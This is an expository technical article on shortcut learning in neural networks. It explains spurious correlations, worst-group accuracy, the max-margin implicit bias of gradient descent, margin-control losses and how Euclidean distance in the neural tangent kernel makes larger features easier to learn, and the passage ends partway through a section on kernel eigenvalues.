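# Shortcut learning in deep neural networks: spurious correlations and Euclidean distance as a measure of similarity

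## Shortcuts, core features and measures of similarity

Shortcut learning is a common way for neural networks to fail. A network learns from labelled examples by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. It has learned a shortcut when its rule works on the training data and ordinary test data but fails when conditions change. A common example is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them. The core feature is the one the designers wanted the classifier to use, in this case the cow.

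In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave a simple demonstration using 4,000 pictures of 200 by 200 pixels, half showing a star and half a moon. Every star was in the top right or bottom left quarter, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. They trained a fully connected network, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, and it classified all the training pictures correctly. It also did well on new pictures with the same layout. They then tested it on 2,000 pictures with the shapes placed anywhere on the canvas. Accuracy fell to 51.0%, where guessing gives 50%, because the network had learned to use the shape's position and had learned almost nothing about the shape itself.

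A simple location rule for pictures like these multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, which is +1 in the top right and bottom left quarters and −1 everywhere else, and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the rule labels the picture "star".

The same team trained a second, convolutional network on the same pictures. It slides small filters across the picture, and its last stage averages each filter's response over all positions, which discards most of the information about location. It scored 100% on the scattered shapes. The two networks had the same training data and optimiser but different architectures, and one relied on location while the other relied on shape. *Shortcuts*, a popular essay about the paper by Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis in The Gradient, argues that there is no reason to expect a network to learn one over the other, because both solve the training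 task. This is right about the data but too strong about networks, since the architecture can favour one solution. The properties of the architecture and training method that together determine which solution a network learns, when several fit the data, are usually called its inductive bias.

### Which rules count as shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four classes, each inside the one before:

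- All possible rules, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever there is a white pixel anywhere.
- Training solutions, which get the training data right. Some of them work nowhere else.
- I.i.d. test solutions, which also succeed on an i.i.d. test set: new examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data, as when someone splits a dataset at random.
- The intended solution, which keeps working on out-of-distribution tests, where the data differ systematically from the training data.

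A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but is not the intended solution. The stars and moons can be told apart by at least two shortcuts, using either their location or the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars.

Scattering the shapes does not change their sizes, so a network that counted white pixels would still have done well on the scattered pictures. The fully connected network fell to chance, so it was almost certainly not counting pixels. The convolutional network scored 100%, but this does not prove that it learned shape, because an out-of-distribution test can only reveal shortcuts that stop working on the test data. Proving that it learned shape would require a test with randomised sizes.

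An i.i.d. test may not detect any shortcuts. If two rules give the same answer on every input the training distribution can produce, they get identical scores on any test set drawn from that distribution, however large. A shape rule and a location rule would disagree on a star in the top left corner, but no such picture appears in the test set. If 1% of shapes are instead in the wrong quarters, the location rule scores 99%. A network that classifies by shape but makes ordinary mistakes might score 98%, so the test would rank the shortcut first.

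In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish two situations. In the first, the core feature is enough to get the label right, but other features predict the label equally well in the data. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally good held-out performance. In systems for images, text and medical records, they found that arbitrary choices such as the random seed changed how the trained models behaved on tests outside the training distribution. In the second situation, the shortcut carries information that the core feature lacks. Their example is a skin lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the best possible i.i.d.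 score requires using the ink, and better i.i.d. performance means more reliance on the shortcut.

The designers of a task decide which features a model is intended to use, and this cannot be determined from the data alone. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) points out that someone might want to sort birds by habitat, which would make the background the core feature and the bird a distraction. It also distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts, which many papers confuse. A spurious correlation is a link in the data between the label and a feature that is not part of the task. A shortcut exists only when a model bases its decisions on such a link. A trained model may use only some of the spurious correlations in a dataset, and *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, builds this distinction into its definitions.

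Researchers disagree about how strong a spurious correlation can be. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label and occurs with more than one label. Steinmann and colleagues object that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. The stars and moons example supports their view, because location predicts the label in every training picture.

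### Training on averages, testing by group

Ordinary training contains no term for what the designers meant. For each training example a loss function ℓ measures how far the network's output is from the right label. In classification it is usually the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right label. Training then minimises the average

L(w) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)],

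where w stands for the weights, x₁ to xₙ for the inputs and y₁ to yₙ for their labels. Gradient descent does this in small steps. It computes the gradient ∇L(w), the direction in which the average loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way: w ← w − η∇L(w). The step size η is the learning rate. In practice each step uses a small batch of examples (100 at a time for the stars and moons). The whole procedure goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation.

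The average training loss weights every example equally, so a kind of example that makes up 5% of the data supplies 5% of the terms. Average accuracy at test time works the same way, so a model that relies on a shortcut can score well even if it fails on the rare examples where the shortcut gives the wrong label. Measuring accuracy separately for different groups of examples can reveal this failure. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) form one group for every combination of label and spurious attribute. The majority groups contain the examples where the shortcut gives the right label, and the minority groups contain those where it gives the wrong one. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst.

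Here are invented numbers for a leaky version of the stars and moons, in which 5% of the shapes sit in the wrong quarters:

| Group | Pictures | Right, model using mostly location | Right, model using mostly shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star in a star quarter | 475 | 470 (98.9%) | 451 (94.9%) |
| Star in a moon quarter | 25 | 5 (20%) | 23 (92%) |
| Moon in a moon quarter | 475 | 466 (98.1%) | 452 (95.2%) |
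| Moon in a star quarter | 25 | 9 (36%) | 24 (96%) |
| All pictures | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |
| Worst group | | 20% | 92% |

The two models have the same average accuracy. Gaps of this size also occur with real data. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. The network's average test accuracy was 94.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

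The measure requires somebody to suspect the spurious attribute and label it before there are any groups to compare, and Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, observe that labelling by hand is often infeasible. Minority groups are also small. In the table, a single picture changes a minority group's accuracy by four points, and Delzer and Bender found that choosing between models becomes unreliable with so few minority examples. The worst group is usually the smallest one in the training data, but *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) makes explicit that it need not be, because which group is worst depends on the model.

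Overfitting differs from shortcut learning. An overfitted network has learned accidental details of its training examples, such as a stray speck in one picture, and it does worse on an i.i.d. test because new examples don't share those details. A network that relies on a shortcut can still do well on the test, because the shortcut is a real pattern in the distribution that both the training and test examples come from. Collecting more data in the same way therefore reduces overfitting but doesn't make the shortcut less useful.

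Label noise means that some labels are wrong, as when a star is labelled "moon". It involves no misleading feature, and a network that fits such an example has usually memorised it. If a network classifies by location, however, label noise and minority examples are hard to tell apart by their loss. A correctly labelled star in a quarter where moons usually appear has a high loss because it contradicts the location rule, and so does a star mislabelled "moon" in a quarter where stars usually appear. Only someone who knows the task can tell that the rule is wrong in the first case and the label is wrong in the second.

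### Older forms of the idea

Shortcut learning is older than deep learning. In the early 1900s, a horse in Germany called Clever Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. A commission of 13 people found no trickery in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and reported in *Clever Hans* (1911) that the horse answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans had been responding to small involuntary movements that people made as the taps approached the right number. "Clever Hans" is still a common name for shortcut learning.

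Geirhos and colleagues also recount a story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling subtle colours apart, even though rats have only crude colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. The Gradient places the experiment at Oxford, but the source is a personal communication from the early 1990s, so the story is best treated as an anecdote.

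In computer vision, the older term is dataset bias. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier to name which of 12 image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. The differences between collections may also hurt object recognition, since classifiers for cars averaged a score of 53.4% on test images from their own collection and 27.5% on images from the others. Much larger and more varied collections can still be told apart. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, got 84.7% accuracy with three web-scale collections, where guessing gives 33.3%. As a control, they split one collection at random into several pretend ones. A network can tell those apart only by memorising individual pictures, and with enough pictures it could not do so. The real collections therefore differ in patterns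 that carry over to new pictures from the same source. A network that relies on such patterns is learning shortcuts rather than overfitting.

### Distance, dot product and cosine

To a computer, a star or moon picture is a vector: a list of 40,000 numbers, one for each pixel. There are several ways to score how alike two vectors x and z are. With d for the number of coordinates, the usual ones are:

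- Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance: ||x − z|| = √[(x₁ − z₁)² + … + (x_d − z_d)²].
- Dot product: x·z = x₁z₁ + … + x_d z_d. The dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length, ||x||².
- Cosine similarity: x·z / (||x|| ||z||), the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It ignores their lengths.

One identity ties them together. Each squared difference (x₁ − z₁)² expands to x₁² + z₁² − 2x₁z₁, and adding up over the coordinates gives

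||x − z||² = ||x||² + ||z||² − 2x·z.

For x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), the squared lengths are 5 and 10, and the dot product is 3 + 2 = 5, so the right-hand side is 5 + 10 − 10 = 5. Computing the squared distance directly also gives 5, since x − z = (−2, 1) has squared length 4 + 1 = 5.

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can disagree. The vector v = (2, 4) is as far from x as z is, at distance √5. But v points in the same direction as x, so their cosine similarity is 1, while that of x and z is 5/√50, about 0.71. If all vectors have length 1, the two measures agree, because the identity becomes ||x − z||² = 2 − 2x·z and the dot product is the cosine.

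If white pixels are 1 and the background is 0, the squared length of a toy picture is its number of white pixels, and the dot product of two pictures is the number of white pixels they share. If a star has 900 white pixels, a moon has 700, and they share 600 when they are in the same place, the identity gives a squared distance of 900 + 700 − 1,200 = 400, so the distance is 20. Two identical stars in opposite corners share no white pixels, so their squared distance is 1,800 and their distance is about 42. In raw pixels, a star is therefore more than twice as far from a copy of itself in the opposite corner as from a moon in the same place.

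Distances can also be measured between a network's representations of pictures. Each layer of a network turns its input into a new vector, called a representation or embedding. The convolutional network's last representation of a picture has 128 numbers, one average for each filter. Moving a star across the canvas changes thousands of pixel values but hardly changes those averages, so two pictures of stars can have close representations even when their pixel values are far apart.

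A kernel is a function k(x, z) that measures how similar two inputs are. The simplest is the dot product. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−||x − z||² / 2σ²), is also common. It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the width σ. The Gaussian kernel gives z and v the same similarity to x because both are √5 away, whereas the dot product gives v a score of 10 and z a score of 5. For very wide networks, the neural tangent kernel describes how a training step on one input changes the network's output on another.

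## A linear classifier that has a perfect feature and still uses the shortcut

The networks in the stars and moons example received only pixels, so to use shape they had to learn to extract it. A classifier can rely on a shortcut even when it is given the core feature directly. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows this with data in which one input coordinate is the label itself.

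### The data and the experiment

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input with d coordinates:

x = [B·z, y, δ₁, …, δ_(d−2)].

The first coordinate is the shortcut. It equals Bz, where B is a constant and the sign z agrees with the label y in 90% of the training examples, so with B = 10 the coordinate is either +10 or −10. The second coordinate is the core feature, which always equals y. The remaining coordinates are noise unrelated to the label, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

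The linear classifier outputs the sign of w·x, a weighted sum of the coordinates. A weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on everything else would classify every possible example correctly.

Puli and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,000 examples with B = 10 and d = 300, using gradient descent on the log-loss (cross-entropy for two classes). They tested it on 1,000 new examples with the correlation reversed, so that the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Training accuracy was 100%, but test accuracy was below 40% and remained below chance even after 50,000 passes through the training data. The final training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so the low test accuracy was not due to the optimiser getting stuck.

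The classifier scored about 90% on new majority examples, where the shortcut gives the right label, but only about 30% on new minority examples. Nine-tenths of the reversed test set is minority examples, so its overall accuracy there was 36% (0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 30). A classifier that relied more on the core feature than on the shortcut would get at least half of each group right. This one classified every minority example in the training set correctly because it had memorised them from their noise coordinates, which doesn't help with new examples.

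### Why training favours small weights

An example's margin, m = y(w·x), is the classifier's score multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the answer is right. The example's log-loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Once the weights classify all the training examples correctly, doubling every weight doubles every margin and lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore lengthens the weight vector without limit, though only its direction affects the answers.

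Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which direction it settles on. It is the direction of the vector that solves this problem:

minimise ||w||² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The argument is that when margins are large, an example with margin m contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m), so the examples with the smallest margins soon outweigh all the others. Each step then adds a combination of those few examples to the weights, and the solution to the minimisation problem is a weight vector built only from such examples.

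The solution is called the max-margin rule. The Euclidean distance from an example to the decision boundary is |w·x| / ||w||. If the smallest margin is 1, the nearest example is at distance 1/||w||, so the shortest weight vector puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example.

Stretching a coordinate changes Euclidean distances. Switching the core feature from −1 to +1 moves an input by 2, while switching the shortcut moves it by 20. Adding 1 to a margin takes a weight of 1 on the core feature, which adds 1 to the squared norm, but a weight of only 0.1 on the shortcut, which adds 0.01.

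The theorem describes a limit, and gradient descent approaches it very slowly. After t steps the loss is proportional to 1/t, but the error in the direction is typically proportional to 1/log t, which shrinks much more slowly. Soudry and colleagues warn that other optimisers, such as Adam, can have a different bias, although Puli and colleagues cite later proofs that Adam has a similar one. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant.

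### The price of memorising the exceptions

The shortcut alone gives minority examples a negative margin, so a rule that relies on it must also memorise them, which increases its norm. Suppose there are k = 10 minority examples, d = 3,000 coordinates and B = 10. A rule that uses only the core feature gives every example a margin of exactly 1 and has a squared norm of 1.

The competing rule, which comes from the proof by Puli and colleagues, gives the core feature no weight. The shortcut gets weight β/B, so it adds β to each majority margin and subtracts β from each minority margin. The noise coordinates get the weights γ·S, where S is the sum of the ten minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. We still have to choose β and γ.

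1. **Minority examples.** S contains the example's own noise vector, whose squared length is about 3,000. The noise weights therefore add about 3,000γ to its margin.
2. **Majority examples.** These overlap with S only by chance. The dot product of two independent noise vectors averages 0 with a standard deviation of √3,000, about 55, and the sum of ten has a standard deviation of √30,000, about 173. Leaving room for three standard deviations, the noise weights subtract at most 520γ.
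3. **Conditions.** Margins of at least 1 require β − 520γ ≥ 1 for the majority and −β + 3,000γ ≥ 1 for the minority.
4. **Solution.** Treating both as equalities and adding them gives 2,480γ = 2. So γ is about 0.00081 and β is about 1.42.
5. **Cost.** The shortcut's weight is 0.142, which contributes 0.020 to the squared norm. S has a squared length of about 10 × 3,000 = 30,000, so the noise weights contribute 0.00081² × 30,000, also about 0.020. The total is about 0.04.

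That is one twenty-fifth of what the perfect feature requires. The calculation does not allow for unlucky overlaps among the minority examples themselves. Allowing three standard deviations for those overlaps too raises the figure to about 0.056, and allowing four in both groups, which is safer with thousands of examples, raises it to about 0.08.

The memorised noise is useless on a new minority example. The margin is −1.42 plus a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the rule misclassifies practically all such examples.

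The classifier uses the shortcut only because that feature is stretched. Without stretching (B = 1), the shortcut would need a weight of 1.42, and the total cost would be about 2, twice that of the core feature.

A rule can also combine the core feature with noise, so the proof can't consider the pure core rule alone. It gives a lower bound on the squared norm of any rule that relies on the core feature at least as much as on the shortcut. If the ten minority examples belong to a training set of 4,000, this bound is about 0.2, well above 0.08, so the max-margin rule must rely more on the shortcut. In this case the shortcut is right for 99.75% of the training examples, a stronger correlation than in the experiment.

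### What the theorem covers

Theorem 1 in Puli and colleagues turns this calculation into a general statement. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that the max-margin rule relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), whenever

- the number of training examples n is larger than N₀,
- the minority group has fewer than n/10 examples,
- d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n), so that there are enough noise coordinates to memorise the minority, and
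- B > C₂·√(d/k), so that the shortcut is stretched enough.

The classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature when B·w_z, the shortcut's contribution to the score, exceeds w_y, the core feature's contribution. Its accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%.

A corollary shows that a linear classifier can use the shortcut despite having a perfect feature, even when it has fewer weights (d) than training examples (n) and so is not overparameterised. An overparameterised model has more adjustable weights than it needs to fit its training data perfectly, and researchers had often blamed shortcut learning on that surplus. A linear model with fewer weights than examples is usually considered safe, especially when a single feature separates the classes.

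However, the constants in the proof are very large. C₁ is about 5.6 million, so for the example with k = 10 and n = 4,000 the theorem requires more than 500 million coordinates, although 3,000 were enough. The theorem proves that the effect exists, but its conditions are a poor guide to when it occurs.

They don't cover the experiment, which had 300 coordinates and about 100 minority examples. Even the simpler construction above fails there, because chance overlaps again have a standard deviation of about 173. Three standard deviations is about 520, which is more than the 300 that memorisation adds to a minority example's margin.

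The max-margin rule probably does not prefer the shortcut in the experiment. A rule that relied on the shortcut would need noise to add at least 1 to the margin of each of the 100 or so minority examples. With 298 noise coordinates, that alone requires a squared norm of about 0.5. The same noise weights would also shift the other 900 margins at random, by about 0.7 in either direction, and compensating for this seems to push the total squared norm above 1, the amount needed to use the core feature.

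If this estimate is right, the max-margin rule in the experiment mostly uses the core feature, and gradient descent would eventually reach it. Slow convergence would then explain the low accuracy after 50,000 passes, since the classifier would have learned the stretched coordinate first and not yet corrected for it. This is consistent with another of the paper's runs, in which ordinary training with 200 coordinates and 1,000 examples reached 100% test accuracy even though the shortcut kept some weight.

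### Missing information and oversized models

Once the core feature is known, the shortcut adds no information about the label, so the best predictor for the training distribution ignores it. This rules out the common explanation that a model uses a shortcut because it adds information about the label, as the surgical ink did in the skin lesion photographs. Puli and colleagues argue that the core feature also determines the label in many standard benchmarks. For example, the colour of someone's hair in a photograph determines whether the right label is "blond". But when they checked the actual labels, they found photographs of blond people labelled "not blond", and the reverse.

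*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) also bases its argument on the smallest norm, but its core feature is noisy and its explanation doesn't involve stretching. In its linear model, a rule that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority examples, while a rule that uses the core feature has to memorise every example on which that feature is misleading, a fixed fraction of the whole training set. If the minority is small enough, the rule that uses the spurious feature has less to memorise and so has the smaller norm.

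The experiments used reweighted training, which multiplies the loss on rare groups so that every group counts equally. On the celebrity photographs, the smallest network reached 74.4% worst-group accuracy, while networks large enough to fit all the training data scored below 40%. A small network cannot memorise the minority examples, so giving them more weight makes it learn a pattern that works for them too. A large network can fit every training example regardless of the weighting, and in the linear model reweighting leaves the max-margin rule unchanged.

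Discarding data worked better. When Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, keeping 3.4% of the photographs, a large network reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy. With fewer majority examples, a classifier that uses the core feature has fewer examples to memorise.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because larger models did worse under reweighting, while Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training gave poor worst-group accuracy in small and large models alike. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes this restriction and analyses ordinary training instead. It proves a trade-off between avoiding the spurious feature and achieving low test loss on data like the training data, which fits the earlier explanation based on information.

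Size still matters in the worked example, but the relevant measure is the number of noise coordinates per minority example. With 300 coordinates instead of 3,000, the same calculation gives the shortcut rule a cost of about 0.77, barely lower than the core feature's. A model can have many noise coordinates per minority example and still have fewer weights than training examples.

### Losses that reward equal margins

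Penalising large weights is the usual way to reduce memorisation, but it does not help much here. In a version of the experiment with 800 coordinates, a very small penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, while larger penalties lowered it below what the classifier achieved with no penalty. When the norm of the weights is tightly limited, relying on the stretched shortcut reduces the loss most.

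Puli and colleagues propose rewarding equal margins instead. The core feature can give every example the same margin. A rule that uses the shortcut gives majority examples larger margins than minority ones, unless noise exactly offsets the difference. Theorem 2, which has no hidden constants, shows that noise cannot do this when d is smaller than n. With probability 1, any linear rule with the same positive margin b on all training examples has weight b on the core feature and 0 everywhere else. To equalize the margins any other way, the noise weights would have to add one exact amount to the margin of every majority example and another to that of every minority example, which means satisfying more random equations than there are weights to adjust.

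The paper calls losses that encourage such rules margin control. The simplest adds a penalty on the squared score:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)) + λm².

Raising the margin lowers the total loss while the margin is small and the log-loss dominates, but raises it once the penalty dominates. With λ = 0.1 the minimum is at a margin of about 1.18, so training on an example past that point reduces its margin. Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced this loss in 2021 as spectral decoupling, with a different justification. Other versions use a gentler logarithmic penalty, damp the score as it grows, or reverse the slope of the loss beyond a chosen margin.

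On the toy data, linear classifiers trained with these losses reached perfect or near-perfect test accuracy, as did a two-layer network that had stayed below 40% with ordinary training.

The team then fine-tuned pretrained networks on three benchmarks: hair colour in celebrity photographs, where the shortcut is gender; Waterbirds, where the shortcut is the background; and toxic comment detection in CivilComments, where the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group. They compared margin control with two methods that first train an ordinary model to guess which examples belong to the minority. Just Train Twice then gives those examples more weight, and Correct-n-Contrast pulls together the representations of examples that share a label but differ in the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The first number in each cell is for training settings chosen with group labels,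 and the second is for settings chosen without them.

| Training method | Hair colour | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
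| Damped score | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Reversed slope | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

The second set of results is more impressive because in practice the shortcut may be unknown. All four margin-control losses beat all three alternatives in that setting. But each figure is an average of only two runs, and ordinary training on hair colour had a standard deviation of 9.4 points in the first setting. Theorem 2 also does not apply to these networks because they are overparameterised, and a large network can produce equal margins in many ways, some of which use the shortcut.

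Whitening is a more direct remedy. It undoes the stretching by transforming the inputs so that every direction has the same variance and no two coordinates correlate. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that after whitening, the max-margin rule is the one with the smallest sum of squared margins among rules whose margins are all at least 1. That sum is smallest when every margin is exactly 1, which the core feature achieves. So on the toy data with fewer coordinates than examples, the whitened rule uses only the core feature.

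Whitening the representations of trained networks before fitting a linear classifier raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points, but it gave no significant gain on MultiNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs. Whitening helps only if the shortcut is the feature that varies most, which may not be true of the words that serve as a shortcut in MultiNLI.

A preference for equal margins can also favour a shortcut. *For Better or For Worse?* (2024) set one colour value of one pixel in each training image to a tiny number whose sign gave the label. It then trained linear classifiers with label smoothing, which aims for a probability somewhat below 1 and so also rewards a fixed margin. The classifiers learned to use only that pixel. Its value was far too small for the max-margin rule to favour it, but unlike the real content of the images, it did not vary within a class. A preference for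 equal margins selects the most consistent feature in the training data, which in the data of Puli and colleagues is the core feature by design. The max-margin rule is also not the only source of the problem. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) found in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that a preference for the shortcut can remain even when the margin is controlled.

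## Why features that fill more of the input are preferred

In the linear example, the shortcut had an advantage because Puli and colleagues multiplied it by 10. Features of real inputs also differ in size. A background usually covers more pixels than the bird in front of it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues built data in which they could change a feature's size without changing how well it predicts the label. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract and use it.

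### Changing predictivity and availability separately

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Given y, both numbers are normally distributed with variance 1, and their means are yμ_s and yμ_c. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches y, which is the best accuracy possible using that feature alone. A predictivity of 0.85 requires μ = 1.0364, and 0.90 requires μ = 1.2816.

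The network receives a vector of 100 coordinates,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The amplification factors α_s and α_c control availability. Raising α_s makes the shortcut a larger part of the input but adds no information about the label.

The core feature always had a predictivity of 0.90, and the shortcut's was the same or lower. Neither feature is perfect, so the best possible classifier may use both. The features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class, and with a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the optimal classifier. They tested both on 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two features and scored them on a scale from −1, for always following the sign of the core feature, to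 +1, for always following the sign of the shortcut. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's.

A network with a positive bias may still use the core feature more than the shortcut. When the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, the optimal classifier scores about −0.67, so a network that used both features equally would have a bias of about 0.67.

The standard network was fully connected, with eight layers of 128 ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. It was trained on 3,200 examples with a squared-error loss. When the two features were equally predictive, the network relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, it also relied too heavily on a shortcut that was less predictive than the other feature. With the shortcut amplified 64 times and a predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks had a larger bias.

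Linear networks had little bias, but one hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it. A feature could also be made more available without extra amplification. In another experiment, both features were amplified equally, but a random network scrambled the core feature before it entered the input. Trained networks then preferred the unscrambled shortcut.

A repeat of the test used pictures of a circle and a square at random positions. The circle's colour encoded the shortcut and the square's colour encoded the core feature. The square covered about 400 pixels and the circle between one and five times as many. ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew. When the circle had four times the square's area, the network was biased towards it even if its colour was less predictive than the square's. Photographs of birds and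 faces gave similar results.

The pixel experiment uses a different scale from the vector experiment, although the paper writes both as α. Changing the colour of a shape with four times the area changes four times as many pixels, which multiplies the squared distance by 4 and the distance by 2. Amplifying a feature fourfold in the vector experiment multiplies the squared distance by 16 and the distance by 4.

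### How distance enters the training step

Suppose a network with output f trains on a single input x. Gradient descent changes the weights by −ηg∇f(x), where η is the learning rate, g is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, and ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. To a first approximation, the output on another input z then changes by

−ηg · [∇f(x)·∇f(z)].

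The dot product in brackets is the neural tangent kernel, k(x, z). It measures how much a training step on x also changes the output on z. In a very wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so a single formula can describe the whole training run.

For a fully connected network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Hermann and colleagues use

k(x, z) = ||x|| ||z|| h(u), with h(u) = [u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)] / π,

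where u is the cosine similarity of x and z. The function h rises from 0 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Strictly, this is the part of the kernel that comes from the output weights. Training the first layer adds another term, which also depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them.

For inputs of a given length, a larger dot product means a smaller Euclidean distance, so the kernel is larger the closer together they are. Two random directions in 100 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between two inputs splits into one part for each feature:

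||x − x′||² ≈ α_s²(z_s − z_s′)² + α_c²(z_c − z_c′)².

A feature amplified fourfold therefore contributes sixteen times as much squared distance.

Suppose input A has z_s = z_c = 1. Input B has the same shortcut value but the opposite core value, and input C has the same core value but the opposite shortcut value. The core feature stays at α_c = 1. The last two columns show how much the output on B and C rises when a training step raises the output on A by 1.

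| Amplification of shortcut | Squared distance A to B | Squared distance A to C | Rise on B | Rise on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 4 | 64 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

If the core feature determines the label, A and C belong to the same class and B to the other. At an amplification of 4, training on A barely changes the output on C, where an increase would help. It raises the output on B almost as much as on A, even though B is in the other class. The network has in effect learned that inputs with this shortcut value are positive.

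This probably also explains why the fully connected network in the stars and moons example learned location. In raw pixels, a star is closer to a moon in the same place than to a star in the opposite corner, so a training step on the first star changes the network's output for the moon more than for the other star.

### When a larger feature beats a more predictive one

How much larger must the less predictive feature be? Hermann and colleagues approached this by rescaling each feature slightly and calculating how much the network's prediction function changed. They call the size of the change the sensitivity, ζ. Their Theorem 4 gives the difference between the two sensitivities as

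|ζ_s| − |ζ_c| = C · (α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c²),

where C is positive. The direction of the bias is therefore

sign[(α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c²)(α_s − α_c)],

with +1 for a bias towards the more available feature and −1 for a bias towards the less available one. If the features are equally predictive, the result is always +1.

For a shortcut with predictivity 0.85 and a core feature with predictivity 0.90, the network favours the shortcut when α_s × 1.0364 exceeds α_c × 1.2816, which means the shortcut's amplification must be more than about 1.24 times the core feature's. If the shortcut's predictivity were 0.75, this ratio would have to exceed about 1.9, and at 0.60 it would have to exceed about 5.1.

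Geometrically, the rule means that the network favours the feature that separates the centres of the two classes by more Euclidean distance. Along each feature's direction, the centres lie at αμ and −αμ, so they are 2αμ apart.

The figure of 1.24 is only a rough guide. The proof replaces h with a parabola and assumes that the examples of each class lie very close to their centre, to make the integrals tractable. If they did, both features would predict the class almost perfectly, but a predictivity of 0.85 requires a wide spread. The theorem also does not give the size of the bias in a trained network. The two sensitivities are equal in the first eight derivatives and differ only in the ninth.

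### Large eigenvalues and fast learning

The kernel also determines the order in which a network learns features. Take a pattern of outputs across the training examples, such as +1 for every bird on water and −1 for every bird on land. Some patterns have a special property: if the network's errors form that pattern, a training step changes the outputs in the same pattern. These patterns are the kernel's eigenvectors, or eigenfunctions when they cover all possible inputs. Each has an eigenvalue λ, which sets the size of the change. With squared error, the part of the error that follows a given pattern shrinks after time t to

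e^(−ηλt)

of its original size.

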